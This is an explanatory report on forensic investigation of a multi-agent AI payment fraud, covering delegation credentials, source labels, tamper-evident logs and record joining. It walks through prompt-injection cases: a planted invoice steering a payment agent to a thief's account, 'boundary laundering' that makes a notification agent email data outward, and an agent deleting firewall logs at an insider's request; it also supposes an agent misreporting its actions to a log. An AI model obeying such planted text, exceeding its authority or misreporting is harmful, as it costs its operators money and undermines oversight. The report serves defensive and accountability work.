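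Just-in-time credentials go further by giving an agent permission only when it needs to take a particular action. Surapani and colleagues suggest that the system check the delegation chain, the operation, its arguments, the timing and the evidence behind the request before issuing a credential. The thief would then need a new credential for the payment, and the request for it would leave a record separate from the bank's. If the credential covered only one account and amount, the thief couldn't reuse it for a different payment.

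An agent needs an identity before it can request a credential. If that identity can also approve everything Payer requests, a thief only has to steal the identity. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate identity from authority. The identity, such as a SPIFFE certificate, proves only which program is asking. The system grants authority for the payment after it has evaluated the user, the policy and the requested call.

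The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code, a process called attestation. This would make it harder for a thief to use Payer's identity from another program or to replace Payer with an altered copy. It would also give an investigator reason to believe that the program using the credential was Payer. In Dana's case, Payer would have passed because its code was intact and it used the credential the company had given it, even though the account number came from an invoice that a stranger had written.

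## On whose instructions did it act?

Dana's name in a token shows who Payer acted for, but not where Payer got the account number. To find the source, an investigator must follow the instruction chain, the sequence of texts that shaped the payment. The chain starts with the company's settings and Dana's request, and includes the invoice that Reader opened.

### The texts that can steer an agent

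| Text | Who wrote it | Authority it should carry | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's settings | The company or its software supplier | Sets the limits for everything below | Exact text, version, dates in force, who changed it |
| User's request | Dana | Directs the task within those limits | Exact words, time, the user's identity |
| Task given to a sub-agent | Ledger, using whatever it has read | No more than Dana's request | Exact text, and the source of each part |
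| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Explain how to use the tool | Text, version, hash, where the company got the tool |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone, including strangers | None, unless the user lends them some | The text as the agent read it, its location, the time |
| Tool results | The tool, and whoever supplied its data | None | Exact result, the call that produced it, the time |
| Stored memory | An agent, during an earlier task | No more than its original source had | The entry, date written, original source, later edits |

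A sub-agent's task is the hardest of these to classify. Ledger wrote Payer's task, but the supplier's name came from Dana and the account number came from a stranger's email. If the log lists only Ledger as the author, it won't show that the account number came from the stranger.

The model reads tool descriptions, which are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. Surapani and colleagues warn that a malicious tool can use its description to override other instructions or send data to an attacker. A description can also become wrong when a developer changes the tool without updating it. With a saved version and hash, an investigator can check whether the description changed between the company's approval of the tool and the payment.

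A hash is enough only if someone keeps the original text. The company can store a hash of its settings with each action because it has a copy of every version. But a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates, and an attacker has a motive to change it, so the company should store what the agent read.

A user can authorise an agent to act on the contents of an outside document. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to "follow this recipe", which authorises the recipe's steps within the scope the user delegated. Dana's request works partly this way, since paying an invoice requires reading the amount from it. It is unclear from her request whether Ledger could also take the account number from the invoice. A company rule that account numbers come only from the supplier file would rule that out.

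### Valid authority, wrong instruction

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. In Norm Hardy's 1988 example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of the same problem. Payer had the right to move the company's money and used it on behalf of a stranger who had no such right but had planted text in the invoice. Unlike Hardy's user, the stranger never dealt with the program directly, so the company's logs contain no login or credential of theirs, and the email may be the only trace.

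A delegation chain can be correct even when the instruction is illegitimate. Dana authorised Ledger, Ledger authorised Payer, and every token could be genuine. If the system checks only whether Payer may send money for Dana, the check will pass.

A direct instruction can make an agent a confused deputy, even without planted text. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider tells it to "apply the security patch on all endpoints" and adds, "please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. Its own permissions cover the deletion, and no check stops it from obeying someone outside the privileged IT group.

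Here an investigator needs the insider's exact words and a record of what the insider had permission to order. If the log records the request only as "patch all endpoints", the deletion will look like the agent's own mistake. Even the exact words leave some room for dispute, because "clean up" could mean removing duplicates, and the insider may claim that the agent misunderstood.

### How source labels work

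A source label is a note attached to a piece of data that records where the data came from. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which describes a way of programming agents, phrases the question these labels are used to answer as "what sources influenced this data?" Developers mainly use labels to block dangerous actions, but a company that also stores them gets a record of the instruction chain.

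Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that labels messages, tool calls, arguments and results. A tool's result can have one label for the whole or a separate label for each field. In the simplest version, a label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and text derived from several inputs is trusted only if all of them were. With ⊔ for "combined with":

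T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A richer label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two labels merges the lists. Text based on Dana's request and the invoice would have the label {Dana, invoice sender}. This label is much more useful for attribution than "untrusted", which doesn't identify anyone.

Nobody can easily see which inputs a model relied on, so by default FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything it read. Before a consequential call, such as a payment, it combines the label on the decision to make the call with the labels on the arguments. Under the strictest rule, the call goes ahead only if

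ℓ(decision) ⊔ ℓ(payee) ⊔ ℓ(amount) ⊔ ℓ(account) = T

A company can relax the rule for particular arguments. When an agent sends a message, for example, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring that the decision to send it and the recipient be trusted, but allowing untrusted text in the message. In a payment, the account number corresponds to the recipient.

In Dana's case, the labels would look like this:

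| Text or value | Who could have shaped it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Company's settings | The company | Trusted |
| Dana's request | Dana | Trusted |
| Emailed invoice | Unknown outside sender | Untrusted |
| Reader's summary of the invoice | The company, Dana, the outside sender | Untrusted |
| Ledger's task for Payer | The company, Dana, the outside sender | Untrusted |
| Amount, £48,200 | The outside sender, then Omar | Trusted once Omar approves it |
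| Account number | The outside sender | Untrusted |

The strict rule would stop this payment, but it would also stop payment of an honest invoice, because the supplier's genuine emails come from outside too. The label on the account number shows that it came from an email, not whether it is correct. To pay anyone, the company would have to take account numbers from its supplier file or have a manager confirm each new one.

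This kind of confirmation is called endorsement, and it turns an untrusted value into a trusted one. Omar's approval could endorse the amount but not the account number, because his screen didn't show it.

Labels wouldn't have stopped the insider in the firewall scenario. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted, although their system allows other labels. To catch the insider, the label would have to identify the user, and the system would have to check whether that user was allowed to order a deletion.

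### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels spread quickly. In the simple version of Costa and colleagues' design, one untrusted result taints the whole conversation and everything the agent writes afterwards. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion", every piece of data ends up with every label. It helps an investigator very little to learn that an account number could have come from any of forty emails.

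FIDES limits the spread by putting untrusted results in variables and showing the model only the variables' names. Ledger could then tell Payer to use "the account in invoice 1" without reading the invoice. The decision to pay would stay trusted, and the account number would keep its own label.

Sometimes the agent has to know what a variable contains. FIDES can pass a question about the contents to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A planted instruction can't fit into a yes or a no, so a company might accept such an answer in a consequential decision. But a false "yes" to "has a manager approved this invoice?" could still cost the company £48,200.

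Other methods are meant to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues cite one that looks for the messages that influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. An estimate could help an investigator decide which email to read first, but it is weaker evidence than a recorded link. Precision also takes time, and the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that tracking with variables or repeated runs slows agents substantially.

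### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data agents read while they do tasks such as handling email or making payments. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with the basic design.

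Dana's case involves several agents, and labels can get lost between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with CaMeL, an earlier design for single agents. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any untrusted data, and a second model, which has no tools, processes that data. Planted text therefore can't add steps to the program.

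Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their programs, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the outside address.

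They call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. An investigator who read only the notification agent's log would see an agent doing what its user asked. The task Ledger gives Payer has the same flaw if it mixes Dana's request with text from the invoice.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each hand-over into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output. The variables keep their source labels. Ledger's hand-over might look like this:

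```
instruction: Pay the supplier the amount provided,
             to the account provided.
variables:   amount   48,200         source: emailed invoice
             account  (new number)   source: emailed invoice
```

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, but only about nine of 4,745 attempts got past them. The attacks may also have been fairly easy to resist, since GPT-5.5 withstood all of them without added protection.

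They measured the effect on task completion using 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Using CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Even with those models, a company would lose about one task in seven, which is a lot for routine work but may be acceptable for payments.

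The tests ran without any rules about which data could go into which tool call. Without such rules, multi-CaMeL could have sent the money to the thief in Dana's case, because a program that pays the account on the invoice contains the same steps whether the account number is genuine or planted. CaMeL does support such rules, called policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that each value carries its sources and permitted readers, and that a policy uses these to allow or deny a call. Without a policy, multi-CaMeL's main benefit to an investigator would be that the note "source: emailed invoice" reached Payer along with the number.

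### Summaries that erase their sources

Most logs probably don't contain source labels, so an investigator may have to work out the sources. This is hard when an agent has rewritten the text. Reader might turn a paragraph of the invoice into "the supplier has updated its bank details", which shares few words with the original and doesn't mention the email.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches a finished run's log for links between untrusted sources and sensitive actions. It looks for exact markers, overlapping text and similar meaning, and it compares long documents piece by piece so that it doesn't miss a single planted paragraph. If the source left no recognisable text in the action, NeuroTaint uses a model to estimate whether the agent would have acted the same way without that source.

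An account number is easier to trace than a paraphrase because agents normally copy it exactly. But NeuroTaint's usual threshold for overlapping text is only 15%. If it compares character by character, two matching digits in an eight-digit account number would be enough to count as a match. An investigator should require a complete match for values like this.

Cai and colleagues built a test of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content was meant to reach or influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. However, FIDES is built to block risky paths, and it treats almost any path from a source to an action as a link. Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that agents had reworded several times.

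These figures are promising, but Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves and ran the agents on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. They also counted a scenario as positive if they had designed it to be, even when the agent ignored the planted text. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agents, the share of positive scenarios that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%. The stronger model probably resisted many of the attacks, so the lower figure doesn't show how many real links NeuroTaint missed.

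Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms occurred when the output covered the same topic as the untrusted source or could have come from the model's general knowledge. An investigator who relied on one of these alarms could attribute the action to an unrelated email.

### Instructions that wait in memory

Suppose Reader saves a note that the supplier has changed its bank account, and Payer uses the note three weeks later. By then the note looks like the company's own knowledge. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that agents can be more vulnerable to malicious memory entries than to direct injections, because they treat old entries as established fact.

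The delay also means that the later payment may belong to another clerk's task. The delegation chain would then correctly name that clerk, even though their request had nothing to do with the invoice. An investigator who reads only the records of that task will find an ordinary memory lookup followed by a payment.

NeuroTaint stores a source label with each memory entry and restores the label when an agent retrieves the entry. In one test scenario, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast on the first day and puts its contents in a report on the fourth. The stored label connects the report to the original document, even though the two sessions have separate logs.

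A label is useful only while its source exists. If the company deletes the invoice after two weeks but keeps the note for a year, the label will point to a missing document. The company should keep the source for as long as any memory entry that depends on it, and then long enough to investigate actions based on that entry. It should also save earlier versions of each entry, because an agent may remove the words "according to an email" when it tidies its notes.

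### What a signed instruction proves

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend signing authorised instructions and using cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions. If Dana signs her request, the signature proves that it was signed with her key and hasn't been changed since. An integrity check on the company's settings can show that the agent started with the approved version. With both, an investigator could rule out a tampered request or altered settings and turn to what the agents read during the task.

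A signature doesn't show that the signer had the right to give the instruction. The insider could have signed the request to clean up the firewall logs. They would then have found it difficult to deny sending the request, but someone would still have had to check whether an employee outside the IT group was allowed to order the deletion.

A signature also doesn't show which text the model followed. Ledger may read Dana's signed request and Reader's unsigned summary together and base its next step on either. Surapani and colleagues describe a protocol, Human Delegation Provenance, that records a person's authorisation and then has each agent sign its hand-over, much like the token chains above. A system using this protocol can reject an action that has no human authorisation behind it, but it would accept the misdirected payment, which did have that authorisation.

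A signature's usefulness also depends on what the signed text specifies. If Dana signs "pay the approved invoices" without a date or task number, someone could submit the same request again next month. If the company signs a template with blanks for the supplier, amount and account, its signature doesn't cover the values that agents fill in later.

Multi-CaMeL's split hand-over could support a more informative signature. Ledger could sign the instruction, the account number and the number's source label together. The signature would then show that Ledger passed on a number it had marked as coming from an email, and Payer's operator could not later claim that the number had arrived without a warning.

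## Can the record be trusted, and what if parts are missing?

Source labels and signed hand-overs help an investigator only if nobody has changed or removed them. Suppose someone at Dana's company wants to hide where the £48,200 went. The simplest way is to replace the new account number in the log with the supplier's usual one. Whether an investigator would notice depends on how the company protects its log and who else holds a copy of the evidence.

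### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a scale that they call integrity strength:

| Level | Protection | How someone could change the account number unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of checking for changes | By editing the entry |
| 1: append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them | By getting round the storage system |
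| 2: hash-chained | Each entry carries a hash that depends on the entry before it | By recomputing the hashes from that entry onwards |
| 3: signed | A digital signature covers each entry or batch, so outsiders can check it without relying on the original system | By using the signing key |

Only two of the existing approaches surveyed in the Aegis paper had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Aegis, the paper's own system, reaches the top level because it both chains and signs its entries.

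The ranking can mislead because it doesn't account for who controls the log. A signed log is easy to falsify if the person who wants to change it also holds the key. An append-only log run by a separate company could be much harder to falsify, although it ranks two levels lower.

The company also has to protect the log from the start. If it signs the log only when the bank asks for a copy, the signature can reveal later changes, but it can't show that the log was still accurate at signing.

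### Changing one entry in a chain

A hash chain computes a code for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here, eᵢ is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means the program joins the two texts before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

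Suppose the log of Dana's case has three entries, and someone has changed the account in entry 2 from 7731 (the thief's) to 2204 (the supplier's). The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Code in the log | Code recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Omar approves £48,200 for the supplier | 4b1e | 4b1e |
| 2. Payer sends £48,200 to the account ending ~~7731~~ 2204 | 9c07 | 31d8 |
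| 3. The bank accepts the payment | e25a | 70bf |

An investigator who recomputes the codes will find the first mismatch at entry 2. If the culprit also replaces entry 2's code, 9c07, with 31d8, entry 2 will pass but entry 3 will fail, because entry 3's code was computed from 9c07. The culprit therefore has to replace entry 3's code, e25a, with 70bf as well, and the whole chain will then pass the check. Anyone can run the hash function, and recomputing the codes takes a computer almost no time.

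To catch this, the investigator needs a copy of e25a that the culprit couldn't reach. If the company had sent the latest code to an outside auditor that evening, the auditor's copy would not match the new ending. With a good hash function, the culprit can't feasibly find a different entry 3 that still produces e25a.

The chain doesn't reveal every deletion. In a three-entry log, removing entry 2 breaks the chain, but removing entry 3 leaves two entries that still match. An auditor can detect this kind of truncation only by knowing from another source where the chain should end. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far on truncation when they write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

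### Checking one entry without reading the rest

To check an early entry against the latest code in a chain, an investigator has to recompute every code in between, which requires the text of all the later entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries, with kᵢ as the hash of entry eᵢ:

left = H(k₁ ‖ k₂)

right = H(k₃ ‖ k₄)

root = H(left ‖ right)

Suppose entry 2 is Payer's transfer. To prove it is in the log, the company gives the investigator the entry and two codes, k₁ and "right". The investigator hashes the entry to get k₂, combines it with k₁ to get "left", and combines that with "right" to get the root. If the result matches a root the investigator already trusts, the entry is the one in the original log.

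Each doubling of the log adds only one code to the proof. Using a working system, Zhang (2026) found in *Right to History* that a proof for 10,000 entries needs 14 codes, or 448 bytes. Zhang also cites Crosby and Wallach's 2009 work on tamper-evident logs, in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 KB.

A second kind of proof shows that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of the current one. An auditor who kept Monday's root could use such a proof on Friday to check that nobody had altered or removed any of Monday's entries, without reading them.

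Both proofs depend on someone outside the company holding the root. If no outsider held it, the company could change the account number, build a new tree and produce a valid proof from it. It could also show the original log to its auditor and the altered one to its bank. Zhang notes that to expose such a split, at least two independent parties must compare their roots, or a root must be published where the log's owner can't change it.

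How often the company sends out a root also matters. If it does so every hour on the hour, outsiders first receive a root covering the 14:32 payment at 15:00. A change to the payment's record at 16:00 would conflict with that root, but a change at 14:50 would not conflict with any root outsiders had.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the program that runs Payer never logged the transfer, the log would still pass every check. These methods protect entries after a program has written them, so they can't show that it logged every event.

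They can't show that an entry is true either. If Payer paid a different account but reported the supplier's usual one to the logging program, the chain would preserve the false number. An investigator who finds the chain intact should conclude only that the entries are what the program recorded at the time.

Signatures don't stop whoever holds the key from rewriting the whole record. The company could change the account number, recompute every later code and sign the new version. The new signatures would be valid, so an outsider could detect the rewrite only by comparing it with an earlier root, an earlier signed copy or some other independent record.

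### Making omissions harder to hide

Denying agents write access to logs, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend, stops them from deleting evidence. The company should also have different people run the agents and the log, because an administrator in charge of both could delete the evidence. Neither step helps much if the logging program relies on the agent to report what it did, so a gateway should write the entries.

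The receiving service can provide evidence outside the company's control. An insider who changes 7731 to 2204 in the company's log probably can't change the bank's record, which still shows where the money went. A separate mail provider might also be able to show when Reader opened the invoice. But no outside service would record Ledger handing the work to Reader, so the company's own log has to cover that step.

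Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry. If the log skips from 118 to 120, someone has removed number 119 or the program failed to store it. The numbers don't reveal an event that never received one, or entries cut from the end. It would help if the company included each payment's number in the reference it sends to the bank. If the bank then had payments 118, 119 and 120 and the company's log stopped at 118, the investigator would know that two entries were missing.

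The agencies also recommend that a person review requests to delete logs. The reviewer should be someone whose own actions don't appear in the entries, and should see what the deletion would remove. Each approved deletion should leave an entry that records its range, reason and approver, so that an investigator can tell an authorised gap from a suspicious one. The reviewer should also approve any schedule for automatic deletion.

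If Reader's log is missing, Ledger's log may still contain the message where Reader passed on the account number, and the invoice may still be in the mailbox. If the full account number is the same in both, that would strongly suggest Reader got it from the invoice. The investigator still wouldn't know what else Reader had read, so they couldn't rule out that a second email or a saved note had contained the same number.

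### PunkGo, a log for agents on personal computers

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, and built a program called PunkGo to provide one. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks their permissions and a usage budget. It numbers each accepted action, adds it to a Merkle tree and gives the agent a receipt with the entry's number and hash. If an action needs human approval, PunkGo logs both the request and the person's answer.

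To test whether the log would reveal tampering, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five entries directly in the database. The altered entry no longer matched the original root. In another test, a program that didn't use PunkGo's code verified proofs for all ten entries in a log.

On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.67 milliseconds to process a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions. It handled roughly 400 actions a second. Zhang considers this enough for personal use, where an agent might take a few thousand actions a day.

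Those figures come from new, nearly empty logs. PunkGo loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry, so it should slow down as the log grows. Producing a proof took 0.03 milliseconds with ten entries and 19 milliseconds with 10,000. Zhang tried to test 100,000 entries, but filling the log took too long. The fault is in the current program, not in Merkle trees, and Zhang proposes loading only the hashes each step needs.

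The gaps in what PunkGo records matter more for an investigation. PunkGo logs what agents claim to have done. An agent runs a command itself and then submits the result, and PunkGo checks the result's format but not whether it is true. Zhang leaves confining the agent to whoever runs it, so a command that the agent ran without submitting the result would leave no entry.

PunkGo also doesn't log actions that it refuses because an agent lacks permission, so an investigator would not see these attempts. In one test, it recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones, as Zhang intended. Zhang argues that attempts use up the agent's budget, which discourages repeated probing. But in the process Zhang describes, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before it calculates how much of the budget to deduct, so these attempts appear to use none of it. Zhang says PunkGo could optionally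 log them.

Anyone with full administrator rights on the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. PunkGo can therefore give owners good evidence about agents with limited rights, but an owner who wants to convince a bank or a court would need to have given the tree's roots to someone else beforehand. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose, but it doesn't yet publish them anywhere.

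### An audit trail for models and approvals

Ojewale and colleagues' Python library records how an organisation trains, tests, approves and deploys a language model. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, with which settings and with whose approval. In Dana's case, a log like this could show whether the company had changed Reader's model the week before the payment, and who had allowed the change.

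Developers attach the library to software they already use. A training program sends the library an entry whenever it starts training, finishes a test or saves a new version of the model. Managers can use a separate command-line tool to enter approvals, temporary exceptions to the rules and formal statements, along with their reasons and any conditions. All entries go into one hash-chained file. A checking function reports how many entries it examined and where it found the first mismatch.

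Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as "modest" but report no measurements of speed or storage. Their examples show that a developer can connect a training program with a few lines of code. The prototype doesn't sign its entries, so anyone who can rewrite the file can recompute the chain. The wider design allows for signatures and storing codes with an outside service.

The library also wasn't designed around agents' actions. Nian and colleagues point out that its event types don't include tool calls, hand-overs between agents or retries. The company would have to add its own entries for Payer's transfer, or use the library alongside a gateway.

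### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes an investigator has no log. For example, someone may have pasted a report by several agents into an email, without the agents' names or any sign of where each one's text starts and ends. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark in each agent's writing so that an auditor can later tell the agents apart.

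A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. Implicit execution tracing slightly changes those scores in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding text. The pattern barely shows in a single token, but over a long passage the agent's choices lean towards it.

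The auditor has a list of the agents' keys and measures how well each token fits each agent's pattern. Single tokens are unreliable, so the auditor averages the scores over a moving window:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)]

Here, x_j(a) is the score of token j for agent a, and w is the window length, normally 64 tokens. The auditor divides the text where the leading agent's advantage changes and assigns each segment to the agent with the best score.

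Nian, Cao and colleagues tested their watermarking method on teams of four, five and six agents running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agents passed messages along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. Across the nine combinations, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, working from unmarked text, each assigned less than a third of tokens correctly. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from watermarking the text, whichever of these methods is used.

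A second result is easy to misread. Nian and colleagues report the token figures in *Auditable Agents* and then add that, with all identifiers removed, attribution was 21.51% to 24.45%. This looks like a steep fall from over 80%, but the two figures measure different things. The token test already had no agent names. The lower figures come from a separate collection of failed tasks, in which a model had to identify the agent responsible for the failure. That is a much harder question than who wrote a passage, and the model often got it wrong even with a complete transcript:

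| How often the model identified the responsible agent | Names in the transcript | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without tracing | 35% to 54% | 0% to 4.17% |
| With tracing | 33% to 54% | 21.51% to 24.45% |

The ranges cover three ways of searching the transcript for the fault. The fair comparison is across the bottom row, where removing the names reduced the number of correct answers by between a third and just over half. The top row makes tracing look better than it is, because a model can hardly name the right agent when the transcript contains no names. If there were four agents, picking one at random would be right 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 21% to 24% is too low to support blaming anyone.

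The mark survives some editing. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by less than 2.4 percentage points, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by a little over five. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text also lowered it by more than five points. Nian, Cao and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark, and they assume that every agent cooperates. To use the mark, a company must also be able to change the model's token scores, which it may not be able to do if it rents the model from a provider.

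Even perfect tracing couldn't replace a log, because it identifies who wrote a text, not what anyone did. Suppose only Ledger's final report to Dana survives, and it includes a paragraph that Reader wrote about the supplier's new bank details. Tracing might attribute that paragraph to Reader, but it couldn't show which invoice Reader had opened, what Omar saw or whether Payer sent the money. It would also be less reliable at attributing the account number alone, which is far shorter than the 64-token window. The method is most useful as a fallback for long texts that have left the system that produced them.

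### Full records and privacy

The record that would best explain Payer's transfer contains Dana's exact words, the supplier's bank details and the full text of the emails Reader opened. Dana may also have pasted a password into her request. A manager could use this record to monitor her, and a thief would find it valuable even if nobody ever needed it for an investigation.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, preferring metadata to raw text, and redacting or aggregating what remains. Their library does this for a running model by storing hashes of each request and reply, with an optional short preview that it can redact by default. The hashes help an investigator only if someone has kept the original text.

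The company should remove passwords and keys before it writes a log entry, because an investigator almost never needs them. It should be more careful about removing other sensitive data. Software that automatically blanks out bank details would protect the supplier but destroy the most important evidence in Dana's case. Encrypting the account number would hide it from everyday users of the log and still let an investigator recover it.

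Deleting data later conflicts with tamper evidence. If the supplier asks the company to erase its details and the company blanks them out, the entry will no longer match its hash. The mismatch looks the same whether the change was lawful or an attempt to hide something.

Zhang suggests encrypting entries with a separate key for each person or organisation, and computing the hashes from the encrypted text. To erase someone's data, the company destroys their key. The unreadable text stays in place, so the tree still passes its checks. Zhang hasn't built this yet, and it works only if the company destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups. The company would also need to encrypt the fields of a payment entry separately, because the entry concerns several parties. If the whole entry were encrypted with the supplier's key, erasing the supplier's data would also erase the evidence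 of what Omar approved.

Access limits can reduce the harm from data the company does keep. Few people need to read full prompts, and Ojewale and colleagues want access to be legitimate, proportionate and auditable. The company could give investigators access to one task at a time and log every entry they open, which would make it harder for a manager to use the record to watch Dana. If the bank needs evidence, a Merkle tree lets the company show it a single payment and its proof without handing over the rest of the day's log.

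If no law sets a longer retention period, the company could keep the full text for as long as suppliers usually take to complain, then destroy the keys that decrypt it but keep the times, tool names and hashes. An investigator handling a later complaint could still find the transfer at 14:32, but could no longer read the sentence in the invoice that caused it.

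## How are the records joined, and can they show why the agent acted?

Even when the records are trustworthy, an investigator still has to join them. In Dana's case, the bank, the payment gateway, the approval software and the mail provider each hold part of the record. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, treats what happened, what caused it and who is answerable as separate questions because each needs a different standard of evidence. Joining the records mostly establishes what happened, but the investigator usually has to run tests as well to find out why an agent chose a particular account number.

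### The procedure, in order

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The company suspends Ledger, Reader and Payer without deleting them, stops any scheduled deletion, and copies the logs, settings, tool descriptions and stored memory. It asks the bank and the mail provider to keep their records too. It can cancel the credential immediately, since this doesn't erase the history of its use.
2. **Start from the harmful effect.** Here that is £48,200 arriving in the account ending 7731 instead of the supplier's account, 2204. Ledger may have done hundreds of other things that day, and most of them don't matter.
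3. **Match the effect to a credential.** The bank's entry gives "svc-finance". The investigator lists everything that could use it, then searches the gateway's log for a call with the same bank reference number.
4. **Follow the identifiers back through the hand-overs.** The trace leads from Payer's call to Ledger's hand-over, and from there to Dana's request.
5. **Align the clocks.**
6. **Attach instructions and approvals.** For each step, the investigator adds what the agent had read by then, any approval it relied on, and what the approver saw.
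7. **Mark each link as proved, inferred or missing.**

Clocks can reverse the story if nobody checks them. Suppose the bank's log puts the payment at 14:31:30, ten seconds before Omar's approval at 14:31:40. Payer would seem to have paid first and asked afterwards. But the gateway sent the request at 14:32:07 by its own clock and received the bank's reply at 14:32:09. The bank must have logged the payment between those moments, so if *d* is the correction to the bank's clock,

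14:32:07 ≤ 14:31:30 + d ≤ 14:32:09

and *d* is between 37 and 39 seconds. The payment therefore came 27 to 29 seconds after the approval, provided the approval software and the gateway use the same clock.

The investigator can also establish the order of some events without timestamps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses three rules to decide that one event happened before another. An agent's own events follow the order in which it produced them, a message precedes whatever its recipient does after receiving it, and a tool call precedes its result. If Payer received Omar's approval and then sent the money, the approval came first, regardless of the timestamps. When the rules don't connect two events, the paper treats them as concurrent, even if one appears higher up in a log.

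A link between two trustworthy records is proved if a unique identifier or a valid signature ties them together. It is inferred if the records are only consistent with each other, for example because the amounts match and the times are close. If a chain has five inferred links, each 90% likely to be right and independent of the others, the whole chain has only a 59% chance of being right (0.9⁵). The investigator should mark each link as proved or inferred, because a single overall verdict hides this uncertainty.

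Sardianos and colleagues are stricter. They would cap every finding at a tier of evidence, decide before deployment which tiers the system can reach, and require a particular tier before a finding names anyone. Before the agents start work, they also want the operator to publish a signed "readiness profile" that states what it will record, what it knows it can't record and how long it will keep the records. If a link were missing, a court could then tell whether the evidence was never collected or had disappeared.

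### When the records belong to several organisations

At least five organisations hold evidence about Dana's payment: her company, its bank, the mail provider, the company that supplies the model, and the bank where someone opened account 7731. The investigator can order only Dana's company to hand over its logs. Getting logs from the others may require a contract, a formal request or a court order, and the shortest retention period may limit how much of the evidence survives.

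There is also no trace identifier that runs through all five, and as Surapani and colleagues point out, each organisation may verify only its own part of the chain. The company should therefore store an identifier for each exchange with another organisation: the bank's reference number with the payment, the email's message identifier with the invoice, and the model supplier's request identifier with each reply. The investigator can then match the records on either side of each exchange, one exchange at a time.

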